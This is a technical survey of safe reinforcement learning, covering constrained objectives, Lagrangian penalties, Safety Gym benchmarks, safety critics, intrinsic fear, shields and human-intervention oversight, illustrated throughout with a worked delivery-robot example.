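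*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the trouble to the multiplier's objective, which is a straight line in λ for a fixed policy. The best λ is therefore at one extreme or the other, even if the cost estimates are exact. If the estimates arrive late, λ also lags behind the policy. The paper adds a quadratic term that makes λ respond continuously. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a control loop, like a thermostat's, and estimates and compensates for disturbances. Its experiments, all in simulation, showed less oscillation.

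A single multiplier also applies the same penalty weight in every state, although some states are more dangerous than others. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses using a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. Updating the network for one state also changes the multipliers of other states, which amplifies the oscillation.

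Designers who choose a limit instead of a penalty still have many other settings to tune. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a Lagrangian learner used as a baseline needed a lower bound on its cost estimates. Without one, the estimate fell to about −800, although the possible range was 0 to 100, and the return collapsed. In one navigation task, a sixtyfold increase in the policy's learning rate reduced the return to about zero.

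An adaptive multiplier helps mainly by finding the right penalty weight. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared adaptive and fixed multipliers on new tasks, using the same trained network. In all five environments, the returns differed by less than 10% and the costs by less than 20%. However, the experimenters had to test candidates to find the fixed value, which was 0.3 in three environments, 1 in another and 10 in the last.

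### What the limit applies to

A limit on expected cost doesn't distinguish between agents that cause the same average harm in different ways. Suppose one robot scrapes one glass display case on every trip, and another scrapes none on 99 trips and 100 on the next. Both average one case per trip, so they have the same expected cost. But the probability of scraping any case on a given trip is 100% for the first robot and 1% for the second, so a limit on that probability could distinguish between them.

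Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. A designer who wants to keep that probability to at most 0.5%, but whose algorithm handles only expected costs, can therefore limit the expected number to 0.005. This limit may be much stricter than necessary. For the erratic robot, the expected number of violations is a hundred times the probability of at least one.

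A sufficiently large penalty can also enforce a limit on probability. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves this, and its argument also applies to the delivery robot. The robot can gain at most 9.8 − 8 = 1.8 points per trip by risking a fall. Under an optimal policy, the expected penalty never exceeds the gain, so for a penalty of P the probability of a fall is at most 1.8/P. A penalty of 360 therefore guarantees a probability of 0.5% or less. This bound is conservative, since any penalty above 90 already reduces the probability to zero.

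For deliveries, the expected number of falls per trip equals the probability of a fall, because a fall ends the trip. The designers still have to choose the period the limit covers. If the chance of a fall is 0.5% per trip, the chance of at least one fall in 1,000 trips is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. To keep the chance at 0.5% over all 1,000 trips, the robot could take the short route only about once in 4,000 trips.

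The strictest formulations require the limit to hold at every step with certainty. They rule out the short route, and the return drops from 8.45 to 8. Wachi and colleagues say that more safety generally means less reward, and they consider limits on single steps easier to handle than limits on totals. A designer can convert a limit on the total into step-by-step limits by tracking how much of it remains. If the limit for a run is 25 and the total so far is 20, the next step may add at most 5.

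### OpenAI's case for separating safety from reward

In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements. Their main objection to penalties is that designers can't tell what level of safety a penalty of a given size will produce until they train the agent. A limit of 5 falls per 1,000 deliveries specifies the required level before training starts. It also sets a point at which the agent is safe enough, which designers usually want.

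Ray and colleagues also conjecture that costs will transfer between tasks better than rewards. A robot that switches to assembling a different product needs a new reward, but the cost for striking a person can stay the same.

One criticism of constraints is that they only move the problem from the reward function to the cost function, where an error is just as dangerous. One reply is that any technique for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. Constraints can therefore be used with the labelling methods described earlier, but they don't protect against wrong labels.

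The paper introduced Safety Gym to measure progress. Its eighteen constrained environments combine three simulated robots with three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) at two densities of obstacles. The layout changes at the start of every run. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. They compared PPO and TRPO, two standard learners that receive no cost signal, with Lagrangian versions of both. They also included CPO, the method from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which calculates a new penalty coefficient at every policy update. The results below are averages over all eighteen environments, scaled so that PPO scores 1:

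| Method | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Average cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian learners roughly kept to the limit but lost two thirds or more of the return. CPO exceeded the limit in almost every environment, which contradicted the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues suspect that approximation errors matter more in these harder tasks. On the four-legged robot, which was the hardest to control, PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero and TRPO-Lagrangian's was about 5% of PPO's, so neither learned to walk safely.

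Ray and colleagues had also criticised fixed penalties for ignoring safety during training. But over all of training, their two Lagrangian learners still incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost, and CPO incurred about 65% of it. Like other model-free learners, all three had to keep committing violations to learn from them. Later papers still use the limit of 25; *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* uses it for its baselines. The limit is convenient for comparisons, but a robot that spends 2.5% of its time in hazardous areas would be unacceptable in most workplaces.

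### Why a limit of zero still leaves violations

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) set the limit to zero in Safety Gym, but both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian kept committing violations after their policies had stopped improving. The learners hovered around the limit, and with a limit of zero, anything above it is a violation.

The next experiments used negative limits, which no policy can meet. With a limit of −1, CPO stopped committing violations but lost much of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved about the same as before.

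They found a better explanation in the cost function. A yes-or-no cost is zero everywhere except inside the hazard, so the learner gets no warning as it approaches. They replaced it with a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard. PPO-Lagrangian then came close to zero violations with a satisfactory reward, while CPO reached zero violations but got much less reward.

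AutoCost automates the design of such a cost. It starts with 50 small neural networks that each convert hazard-sensor readings into an additional cost. It trains a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent with each network, keeps the 10% of networks that led to the fewest violations, alters them at random and repeats the process. The best network assigned a cost to positions next to a hazard as well as inside it. With this extra cost, both methods reached zero violations in the original task and in three others with different goals or obstacles, though they earned less reward. On the four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations. A hand-made safety margin three times the normal size also eliminated violations, but it reduced reward more.

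The delivery robot shows why penalising an agent before the harm occurs is effective. On the short route, it touches the edge tile on 20% of trips and falls on 2%. If the designers penalise the edge tile instead of the fall, the short route is worth 9.8 − 0.2P, and a penalty just above 9 is enough to make the robot avoid that route, compared with 90 for the fall. The robot also receives the penalty ten times as often. But someone has to know that the edge tile is dangerous. The designers could supply this knowledge themselves. AutoCost obtains such knowledge by training a hundred agents in each round of its search. All of them collide with things while they learn, so the method is practical only in a simulator.

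Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that a safer policy commits fewer violations and so collects fewer examples of them. The delivery robot, for instance, stops collecting examples of falls once it settles on the long route. With fewer examples, the policy's estimate of which states are safe gets worse, which can make the policy unsafe again.

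*Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) adjusts rewards before the agent reaches its cost limit. Zhang and Guo train a safety critic, which here predicts the cost still to come, and add its prediction to the cost so far. They then multiply each reward by a weight that depends on this total. With their example settings and a limit of 25, the weight is about 0.996 at a total of 20, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26, so a positive reward becomes a loss once the agent is on course to exceed the limit. They report a better overall balance of safety and reward than the methods they compared it with. However, the formula relies on positive rewards. No weight can turn a reward of zero, such as the robot gets when it falls, into a loss, and a negative weight turns a negative reward into a gain.

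Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, make the policy safer in small steps instead of forcing it to meet the limit at once.

### Is a constraint more than a penalty?

One objection to OpenAI's case is that a constraint is part of the objective, specified slightly differently. The designers want deliveries without falls, and a penalty and a constraint can both express that. On this view, constrained learning is mainly a way to describe the right goal, and it helps with safe exploration only to the extent that it restricts what the agent tries during training.

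The robot example partly supports the sceptic. When the Lagrangian method finds the right multiplier, the agent is maximising reward minus 90 points per fall, which is an ordinary penalty. But at exactly 90 the two routes are worth the same, so only the limit gives the robot a reason to make a quarter of its trips short rather than all or none. A fixed penalty can produce 20 falls per 1,000 trips or none, but it can't reliably produce 5.

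A defender of constraints can also point out that a company that wants to train a self-driving car without a single collision will count each one as a mistake, whatever the car's objective contains. Its engineers can use that knowledge to steer training, for instance by forbidding certain actions from the start. The constraint then guides training as well as describing the final goal. A standard Lagrangian learner doesn't achieve this, because it raises the penalty only after collisions have happened.

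The sharp line between reward and cost may also be artificial. A robot arm crashing into a table and movements that wear out its joints are both undesirable, but it's not obvious whether wear should count as a cost or as a reduction in reward. Another option is to add up the losses over the whole of learning, compared with the best possible behaviour. If a catastrophe is large enough to dominate that sum, a learner has to be safe while it learns to keep the sum small, and separate safety rules become less important. Ray and colleagues' average cost over all of training is a similar measure, restricted to safety. Measuring losses this way doesn't explain how a learner could avoid a catastrophe that it has never experienced.

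### What the robot must be able to observe

Penalties can teach an agent foresight, so the objection that they presuppose the ability they are supposed to teach is wrong in this case. Suppose the designers set the penalty at 100 and the tilt sensor reports only falls. From the edge tile, the robot finishes the trip nine times in ten, so the tile is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The short route leads to that tile on a fifth of trips, so it is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7.8, slightly less than the long route. The robot learns that the edge tile is dangerous and that it should avoid the corridor leading there, even though only falls are labelled, but it has to fall enough times in training to estimate these values.

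Foresight of this kind does require observations that differ where the danger differs. Suppose the robot relies on a camera, and an open stairwell looks exactly like a dark carpet. Of every 100 dark patches in its way, 95 are carpets and 5 are stairwells. Driving on earns 10 if the patch is a carpet and −P if it is a stairwell, and a detour always earns 8. Since the images are identical, a robot without other information has to treat all the patches alike. Driving on is worth

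0.95 × 10 − 0.05P = 9.5 − 0.05P,

which is better than the detour if P is below 30 and worse if it is above. With a small penalty, the robot drives into every stairwell. With a large one, it avoids all the stairwells and all 95 carpets as well. If it could tell them apart, it would earn 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9 without a single fall. No penalty gets it there, even though the tilt sensor labels every fall correctly.

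A constraint does no better than a penalty. If falls are limited to 0.5%, the robot may drive on at one dark patch in ten, chosen at random, which earns 8.15. If the only way out of the parcel room crosses a dark carpet, a large penalty stops the robot from making any deliveries. A depth sensor would solve the problem, and a reliable map might too, because either would give the robot different information about the two places.

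Safety Gym doesn't test for this. Each of its simulated distance sensors detects only one kind of object, so a hazard never looks like a goal or a harmless obstacle, and AutoCost's extra cost relies on the same sensors. Good results in these environments come from learners given a correct label and a clear view of the hazard, so they are no evidence that a learner would cope with camera images in which a carpet and a stairwell look the same.

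## Predicting danger and blocking actions in advance

Learning from falls takes many trips and repeated falls, even if a tilt sensor registers every one. If the delivery robot has a 2% chance of falling on each short trip, its first fall comes, on average, on the 50th trip, and it has a 4.8% chance of completing 150 trips without falling. A single fall is also weak evidence about the size of the risk. To estimate a 2% risk with a standard error of half a percentage point, the robot would need about 780 trips and 16 falls.

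In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) accept that an agent must fail a few times in training if it learns about failure only from a yes-or-no signal in its own experience. Designers can reduce the number of falls by training a model that predicts them from few examples. They can avoid falls altogether only if they know enough to work out, before the first trip, which actions could end in one.

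### What a safety critic estimates

A safety critic is a learned estimate of the probability that an action leads to a violation later. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define it by a recursion. If state s is itself a violation, Q(s, a) = 1. Otherwise

Q(s, a) = γ × the average of Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and γ is a discount factor. The critic is a neural network, and training moves its estimate on the left towards the value on the right.

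In the delivery robot example, γ = 1 and a fall has the value 1. The robot falls from the edge tile one time in ten, so the tile has the value 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. It drifts onto that tile from the corridor before it one time in five, so the corridor has the value 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

The recursion lets the robot learn risks with fewer falls because it can reuse in one place what it learned in another. Suppose it already knows that edge tiles carry a risk of 0.1, and the company opens a second corridor past a similar tile. The robot then only has to count how often it drifts onto the tile. It could estimate the new corridor's risk to within half a percentage point in about 64 trips, with one or two falls. Counting falls alone would take the 780 trips and 16 falls.

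Srinivasan and colleagues use the critic as a mask that blocks any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold ε. If every action the agent samples is above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. With a threshold of 0.05, the mask lets the delivery robot enter the short route, because the estimate for entering it is only 0.02. On the edge tile the estimate rises to 0.1, but every action there carries the same risk, so choosing among them can't reduce it. The robot still falls 20 times in 1,000 trips, as it would without a critic. The designers would have to set the threshold below 0.02 to keep it off the short route.

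A late warning is useful if the agent can still act on it. If the robot could back away from the edge tile with a risk of 0.02, the mask would forbid driving on but allow backing away. The risk of the short route would then be 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4%.

Discounting can delay the warning further. With γ = 0.9, a fall that is certain to happen in 30 steps has a value of 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042, which is below the threshold of 0.05. The estimate rises above the threshold only 28 steps before the fall. That may be enough warning for a slow robot in a corridor but too little for a loaded lorry.

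### Intrinsic fear

An agent can also forget how to avoid accidents. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. A DQN usually trains on a store of recent experience. Once the agent stops having accidents, the old ones drop out of the store, the network forgets them, and the policy can drift back towards the actions that caused them. A large penalty doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the store together with the accident.

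They demonstrated the problem in a game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves 0.01 to the left or right with random noise, and receives a reward equal to its height at every step. It falls off if it passes either end. The simple solution is to move left above a certain height and right below it. The DQN soon found a good policy, but with further training it ended up always moving right.

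Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which learns to recognise states that come shortly before a catastrophe. It works in three steps:

1. After a catastrophe, the program copies the last few states before it into a danger store and the earlier states of that run into a safe store. The number of states it counts as dangerous is the fear radius.
2. The fear model learns to tell the two kinds apart, using batches drawn half from each store.
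3. When the DQN updates the value of an action, the program subtracts λF(s′), where F(s′) is the fear model's output for the next state and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The danger store keeps its examples permanently, so the agent can still recognise dangers it no longer meets. Replaying past catastrophes to the DQN more often, without a fear model, brought no improvement. In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids, the method also reduced lost lives and raised the score. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with a fear model learned quickly.

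F is not a real probability, because half of every training batch comes from the danger store. Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 short trips of 20 tiles each, and the fear radius is 1. The danger store then holds only 20 visits, all to the edge tile. In the safe store, the edge tile accounts for 180 of about 20,000 visits, or 0.9%. A well-trained fear model would give the tile 1 / (1 + 0.009), or about 0.99, although the true risk is 0.1. This does no harm if the designers tune λ to match, but comparing F with a threshold of 0.05 would make no sense.

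The paper also limits how much the added penalty can reduce reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the average reward falls by at most λε. At λ = 40, spending even 1% of the time in danger states allows a loss of 0.4, so the guarantee is weak unless good policies spend almost no time in them.

Intrinsic fear requires only that the designers can recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. The fear model then learns to predict catastrophes, but the agent still has to experience some to fill the danger store.

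### Failing where failure is cheap

Srinivasan and colleagues move those failures to an easier task, where they do little damage. Their method, safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), first trains a policy and a safety critic together on this task, which could use a simulation or a slow-moving robot. The agent then learns the real task, and from the start the critic blocks actions it predicts are unsafe.

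The critic needs training data with many failures, but if it learns from an untrained agent's behaviour, it assigns a high risk even to careful actions because reckless ones follow them. For example, the delivery robot's short route has a risk of 0.4% if the robot backs away whenever it touches the edge tile, but 2% if it drives on. SQRL therefore trains the critic on the behaviour of the masked policy. During this phase, it also favours actions just below the threshold, where the critic learns most about the boundary between safe and unsafe.

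In one test of SQRL, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run at 0.4 metres per second after training at 0.3. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, about a third as often as an ordinary learner. In a navigation task beside lava pits, SQRL's fall rate was 1%. When a simulated hand had to rotate a cube, it dropped the cube least often with SQRL, but the ordinary learner rotated it more successfully. SQRL's mask was sometimes too cautious for the harder task.

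SQRL comes with a proof that every policy in the second phase stays within the threshold. The proof requires the first phase to produce an exact critic, with training data that cover every state and action the agent will meet later. It also requires that every safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state, and that any action that can lead directly to a violation does so with a probability above the threshold ε. An action with a 1% chance of an immediate accident would break the last assumption if the threshold were 5%. Srinivasan and colleagues did not make these assumptions in their experiments.

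### Overestimating danger on purpose

Bharadhwaj and colleagues let the agent learn on the task itself and bias the critic towards caution. While the critic trains, an extra term raises its estimates of danger for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. Untried actions may therefore look more dangerous than they are.

The threshold changes with the agent's record. If χ is the failure rate the designers accept, the agent may take actions with an estimate of at most

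(1 − γ) × (χ − the recent failure rate).

With γ = 0.99, an accepted rate of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate rises above 3%, the threshold becomes negative. A probability can't be negative, so no action meets the threshold, and the agent takes the least dangerous action it can find.

In five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it, the method cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. One of the weaker alternatives was an ordinary learner with a penalty of 10 for each failure. Setting the accepted failure rate to zero still left quite a few failures. The critic is a neural network that starts out inaccurate, and failure rates took about 500 runs to drop to the accepted level. For the hardest task, a walking robot, every method began with a controller that could already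 keep the robot standing.

### How often learned critics are wrong

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, work on walking robots, where a scuffed foot may cause a fall several steps later. Their critic predicts whether the robot will stay upright for the next H steps. After each run, a program labels a state unsafe if the run ended within H steps of it. If H is too small, the critic misses slow failures. In the delivery robot's corridor, a critic with a one-step horizon would predict no risk, because the robot has to reach the edge tile before it can fall. Longer horizons prevented more slow failures in simulated tests, but they made the critic harder to train, and it could become too cautious when conditions changed.

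Like that of Lipton and colleagues, the method keeps unsafe examples in a separate store so that the critic doesn't forget earlier kinds of failure as falls become rare. A filter then changes the robot's planned action as little as possible while keeping predicted safety from dropping too far. The full method reduced falls under random disturbances and on uneven ground, and its returns were close to those of the comparison methods.

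In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often the critic is right, which success on the task doesn't show. Their agent learns from recordings and doesn't act during training. Once deployed, it generates 16 possible actions at each step, drops those the critic rates unsafe, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. They counted a step as unsafe if a violation followed at any time before the run ended.

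| Task | Unsafe steps that the critic rated safe | Safe steps that the critic rated unsafe | Steps rated safe that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% | 94.4% |
| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% | 97.0% |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% | 89.7% |
| AntVelocity | no violations occurred | 9.2% | 100% |
| SwimmerVelocity | no violations occurred | 20.3% | 100% |

The results in the last column look good mainly because most steps were safe. The critic failed to flag between one in eight and one in four of the steps that led to violations. Some of these errors may be due to the policy, which can cause a violation by acting badly later, even if the situation was safe at the time. The agent still stayed within the cost limit on every benchmark task because the limit allows some violations.

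In principle, choosing the most rewarding action that passes the filter could make such errors worse. Suppose 5 of 16 candidate actions are unsafe, and the critic independently passes each of them with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the agent will take it if it offers more reward than the other actions that pass. Keswani and colleagues found no sign of this in their tests. In a hopping task, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 16 reduced the cost from 40% of the limit to zero, perhaps because a larger set is more likely to contain a good safe action.

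An agent that learns from recordings doesn't commit violations during training, but the recordings contain violations that others committed. Keswani and colleagues couldn't train on violation-free runs alone, because fewer than 3% of the runs in the datasets had zero cost. When they kept only the 20% of runs with the lowest cost, which still included some violations, the agent stayed within the cost limit but generally earned less reward.

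### When recognising the danger doesn't prevent it

An accurate warning can come too late. In Cart-Pole, an agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. Lipton and colleagues first tried a short fear radius, and some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept dropping the pole. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger for exactly the five moves before the catastrophe, when no push could save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could tell mildly dangerous states from hopeless ones. Lipton and colleagues then widened the radius to 20.

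The agent may also have time to avoid the danger but accept it because the reward outweighs the fear penalty. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, agents with a fear model scored much higher than ordinary ones but lost lives at a similar rate. Lipton and colleagues suspect that these agents found a strategy that earned enough reward to make up for the catastrophes.

A mask can't be outweighed in this way, but it permits any action whose predicted danger falls below its threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues placed an agent in front of a narrow bridge between two lava pits, with random disturbances to its movements. The agent took the long way round when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2. Raising the threshold was enough to permit the crossing, even without a worse critic. Designers who want an agent to avoid a danger it can recognise must also decide how much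 of that danger is acceptable, and make sure the agent has a safe action to take.

### Computing a shield from a model

A shield is a component outside the agent that replaces unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. A mask based on a learned critic is one kind, and it inherits the critic's mistakes. The classical kind, which Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, take as their starting point, uses a calculation instead:

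1. The designers label the unsafe states.
2. They supply a model that lists which states can follow each action in each state.
3. A program adds every state from which all available actions might lead into the unsafe set, and repeats this until the set stops growing.
4. In the remaining states, the shield permits only actions that cannot lead into the set.

For the delivery robot, the designers label the bottom of the stairwell unsafe. The program adds the edge tile, because the robot may fall from it whatever it does. It also adds the corridor if the robot can't turn round there. It leaves out the parcel room, because the robot can still take the long route from there. The shield blocks the short route from the first trip onwards, so the robot earns 8 a trip and never falls. No accident is needed to identify the unsafe states, and the policy doesn't have to recognise them.

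The designers supply the knowledge instead. If they forget to mark the stairwell on the map, the shield permits the short route and the robot falls as often as before. If they mark the stairwell but model the robot as always driving straight, the shield still permits the short route.

### How much room is left

Where the designers can measure distance to a hazard, they can calculate more than a yes or no. Let margin(s) be the distance from danger in state s, with negative values inside the unsafe region. The reachability value is

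V(s) = min{margin(s), max over actions of V(next state)}.

The minimum is the closest the agent comes to danger, and the maximum is that value when the agent takes the best available actions from now on. If V(s) is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent a violation.

Suppose the robot rolls towards the edge of the loading dock. At each step it can change its speed by up to 1 metre per step, and it then moves at the new speed. If it is 4 metres from the edge and moving at 3 metres per step, the best it can do is brake to 2, then 1, then 0. It moves to 2 metres from the edge, then to 1 metre, where it stops, so V = 1. If it is 2 metres from the edge at the same speed, the same braking takes it to the edge after one step and 1 metre past it after two, so V = −1. The present margin is positive in both cases, but in the second the robot can no longer avoid falling.

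A shield can now check each action. If the robot is 4 metres from the edge and holds its speed of 3, it will end up 1 metre from the edge at the same speed, where V = −2. If it brakes, V stays at 1. The shield therefore permits only braking.

Keswani and colleagues learn the same quantity from recordings, with the sign reversed so that positive values mean danger. They have no measured distance, so the margin takes only two values, one for violations and one for everything else. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* trains several reachability critics on the same data from different starting weights. These critics replace the sum in ordinary value learning with a maximum, so that the worst moment counts instead of the total. A learned reachability value can be wrong in the same ways as any other critic, whereas the dock calculation is as accurate as the designers' figures for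 distance and braking.

### When some risk is unavoidable

The robot's short route illustrates a problem with classical shields, which block any action that might lead to a violation, even if the chance is one in a million. On a floor where the wheels could slip anywhere, the shield might leave the robot with no permitted action.

Some shields, called δ-shields, compare each action with the safest one available. They block an action if its risk, multiplied by a factor δ, is above the lowest achievable risk. If the long route had a risk of 0.5% and δ were 0.25, the shield would permit actions with up to four times that risk, so the short route at 2% would just pass, even if the designers had asked for at most 1%. Heck and colleagues point out that δ-shields therefore don't guarantee a limit on the total risk.

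They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without sometimes blocking agents that would have respected it. A modified version of the delivery robot example illustrates the argument. A lift takes the robot to one of two floors, each with probability 0.5. Each floor has a safe corridor and a shortcut that always ends in a fall, and the designers accept a 50% chance of falling. A robot that takes the shortcut on only one floor meets the limit, whichever floor that is, but a robot that takes it on both floors always falls.

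On the first floor, the shield can't observe what the robot would have done on the second. If it permits both shortcuts, it fails to stop the third robot, but if it blocks either, it interferes with a robot that was within the limit. Classical shields avoid this problem because they permit no risk on either floor.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else, and tracks the risks the agent has taken so far. Suppose the limit is 5% for a working day and each short trip carries a 2% risk. Two short trips use up 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, and a third would bring the total to almost 6%. The shield may therefore allow the robot to take the short route in the morning but block it in the afternoon, although the stairwell hasn't changed. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything else.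 In the experiments, optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and had limited safety guarantees, while pessimistic ones permitted the same actions as classical shields.

The third option is to commit to some of the acceptable policies and rule out others. For the two floors, that means permitting one shortcut and blocking the other from the start. Heck and colleagues build such shields step by step from records of what agents have done. Every version keeps agents within the limit, and later versions permit more, but a permissive shield can require very many records. All of these guarantees hold only for the model that the designers supply.

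### How much the designers have to know

In *AlwaysSafe*, Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021) reduce what designers need to supply. They observe that many details of a task affect the reward but not safety. The designers therefore give the agent a model of the safety-relevant part, and the agent learns the rest. For example, a mobile robot's designers can mark the stairs on a map without knowing where the robot will deliver parcels.

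AlwaysSafe calculates whole policies and limits their expected cost, rather than blocking single actions. One policy uses only the designers' model, so its expected cost is certain to be within the limit, but it ignores information that could increase the reward. A second policy uses everything the agent has learned. Before using it, the program checks its expected cost under every version of the environment consistent with the data. If the cost exceeds the limit in any version, the program uses the first policy instead.

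On a small grid with a cliff, a comparison learner without the safety model exceeded the cost limit for hundreds of runs. AlwaysSafe never exceeded it, and also lost less reward while learning. However, every feature of the cliff task mattered for safety, so the designers had supplied a complete model of how the agent moves and what is dangerous, leaving only the rewards to learn. The limit applies to the average cost, so a single run can still exceed it.

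Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, describe a shield with a backup policy, which learns to be as safe as possible while the main policy learns the task. Before each action, the shield checks how likely a violation would be if the agent took that action and the backup policy then took over. If the risk is too high, the backup policy acts immediately. RECREG has three versions, which differ in what the designers know:

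- With a complete model of the environment, the shield calculates the risks exactly and keeps to the limit from the beginning of training.
- Without one, it can estimate a model from the agent's experience and look a limited number of steps ahead. The guarantees are then statistical.
- In the last version, it learns a safety critic directly. The guarantee is that the critic's estimates become correct eventually, which says nothing about how many violations come first.

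The main guarantee also requires that the backup policy can keep the agent safe from its starting position. Someone still has to label the violations in all three versions, but the labels can cover rules that depend on what happened earlier, such as the HazardWorld benchmark's ban on walking on water after grass. The program adds a record of past events to the state, so stepping on water before grass and stepping on it after grass count as different states.

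RECREG's shield also divides the risk allowance among the steps, so the agent can't use all of it at every step. An allowance of 5% over 100 steps leaves 0.05% for each. Unlike SQRL's critic, RECREG's risk estimate gives a distant violation the same weight as one at the next step.

In small environments, the experiments agreed with the theory. A version for larger environments uses a learned model to predict the future. It reliably reduced violations, but its guarantees depend on how well the model is calibrated. From the first version to the last, the task of recognising danger moves from the designers to a learned model, so the risk of violations during training comes to depend on that model.

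### What the agent learns behind a shield

A shield that prevents every mistake also prevents the agent from learning to avoid mistakes by making them. Suppose the delivery robot chooses the short route, but the shield sends it along the long one, and it receives a reward of 8. What the robot learns depends on whether the training program credits that reward to the route it chose or the route it took.

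If the program credits the robot's own choice, both routes appear to be worth 8. The robot has no reason to prefer either, so if the company removes the shield, it may pick between them at random and fall on 1% of trips. If the program credits the action the robot carried out, the estimate for the short route never changes. A robot that made thirty lucky short trips before the company installed the shield will still value that route at 10. Without the shield, it will take the short route every time and fall on 2% of trips.

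The designers can avoid this by penalising the robot for every intervention. With a penalty of 1 point, choosing the short route earns 7 points and choosing the long one earns 8, so the robot learns to choose the long route itself. SQRL similarly adds the critic's estimate to the policy's objective in its second phase. Ju and colleagues add a term to the training objective that makes the policy anticipate the filter and need it less often. They also warn against adding a filter only after training, because the robot then ends up in situations that its policy would not have led to and that it has not practised.

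Like other penalties, a penalty for interventions depends on a detector, which here is the shield. The robot learns to avoid what the shield blocks, which may differ from what is dangerous. If the shield misclassifies a dark carpet as a stairwell, the robot will avoid the carpet even after the company removes the shield. If the loading dock is missing from the designers' map, the shield never intervenes there, so the robot learns nothing about the dock until it falls off the edge.

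## Using human oversight

A shield protects the delivery robot only from dangers that the designers put on the map. If they left out the loading dock, a person walking beside the robot could still press a stop button before it rolled over the edge. The person needs no map or formula but must pay attention at the right moment, and training can take millions of steps. Research on human oversight therefore studies how little of a person's time a learner needs, and how far designers can rely on the person during that time.

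### Blocking catastrophes by hand in three Atari games

An early test came from Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*. Their method, human-intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), has three phases:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watches the agent play a slowed-down game. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it. The program carries out a safe action instead and gives the agent a penalty.
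2. The program trains a neural network, called the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would block.
3. The person leaves and the game returns to normal speed. The Blocker takes over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training and never stops checking the agent's actions.

The Blocker is a shield trained on a person's decisions. Missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a safe action, so the researchers first set the Blocker's threshold low enough to block actions at the slightest sign of danger. They then raised the threshold until the agent was free enough to learn the game.

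Events in an Atari game do no real harm, so the researchers chose which outcomes to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not die on the first level. Two of the researchers watched the agent play.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but an agent that trains for 16 million frames at the lower rate still dies about 1,600 times.

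The Pong Blocker also worked on agents not used in its training. One of them had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped it every time.

### Why the penalty alone was not enough

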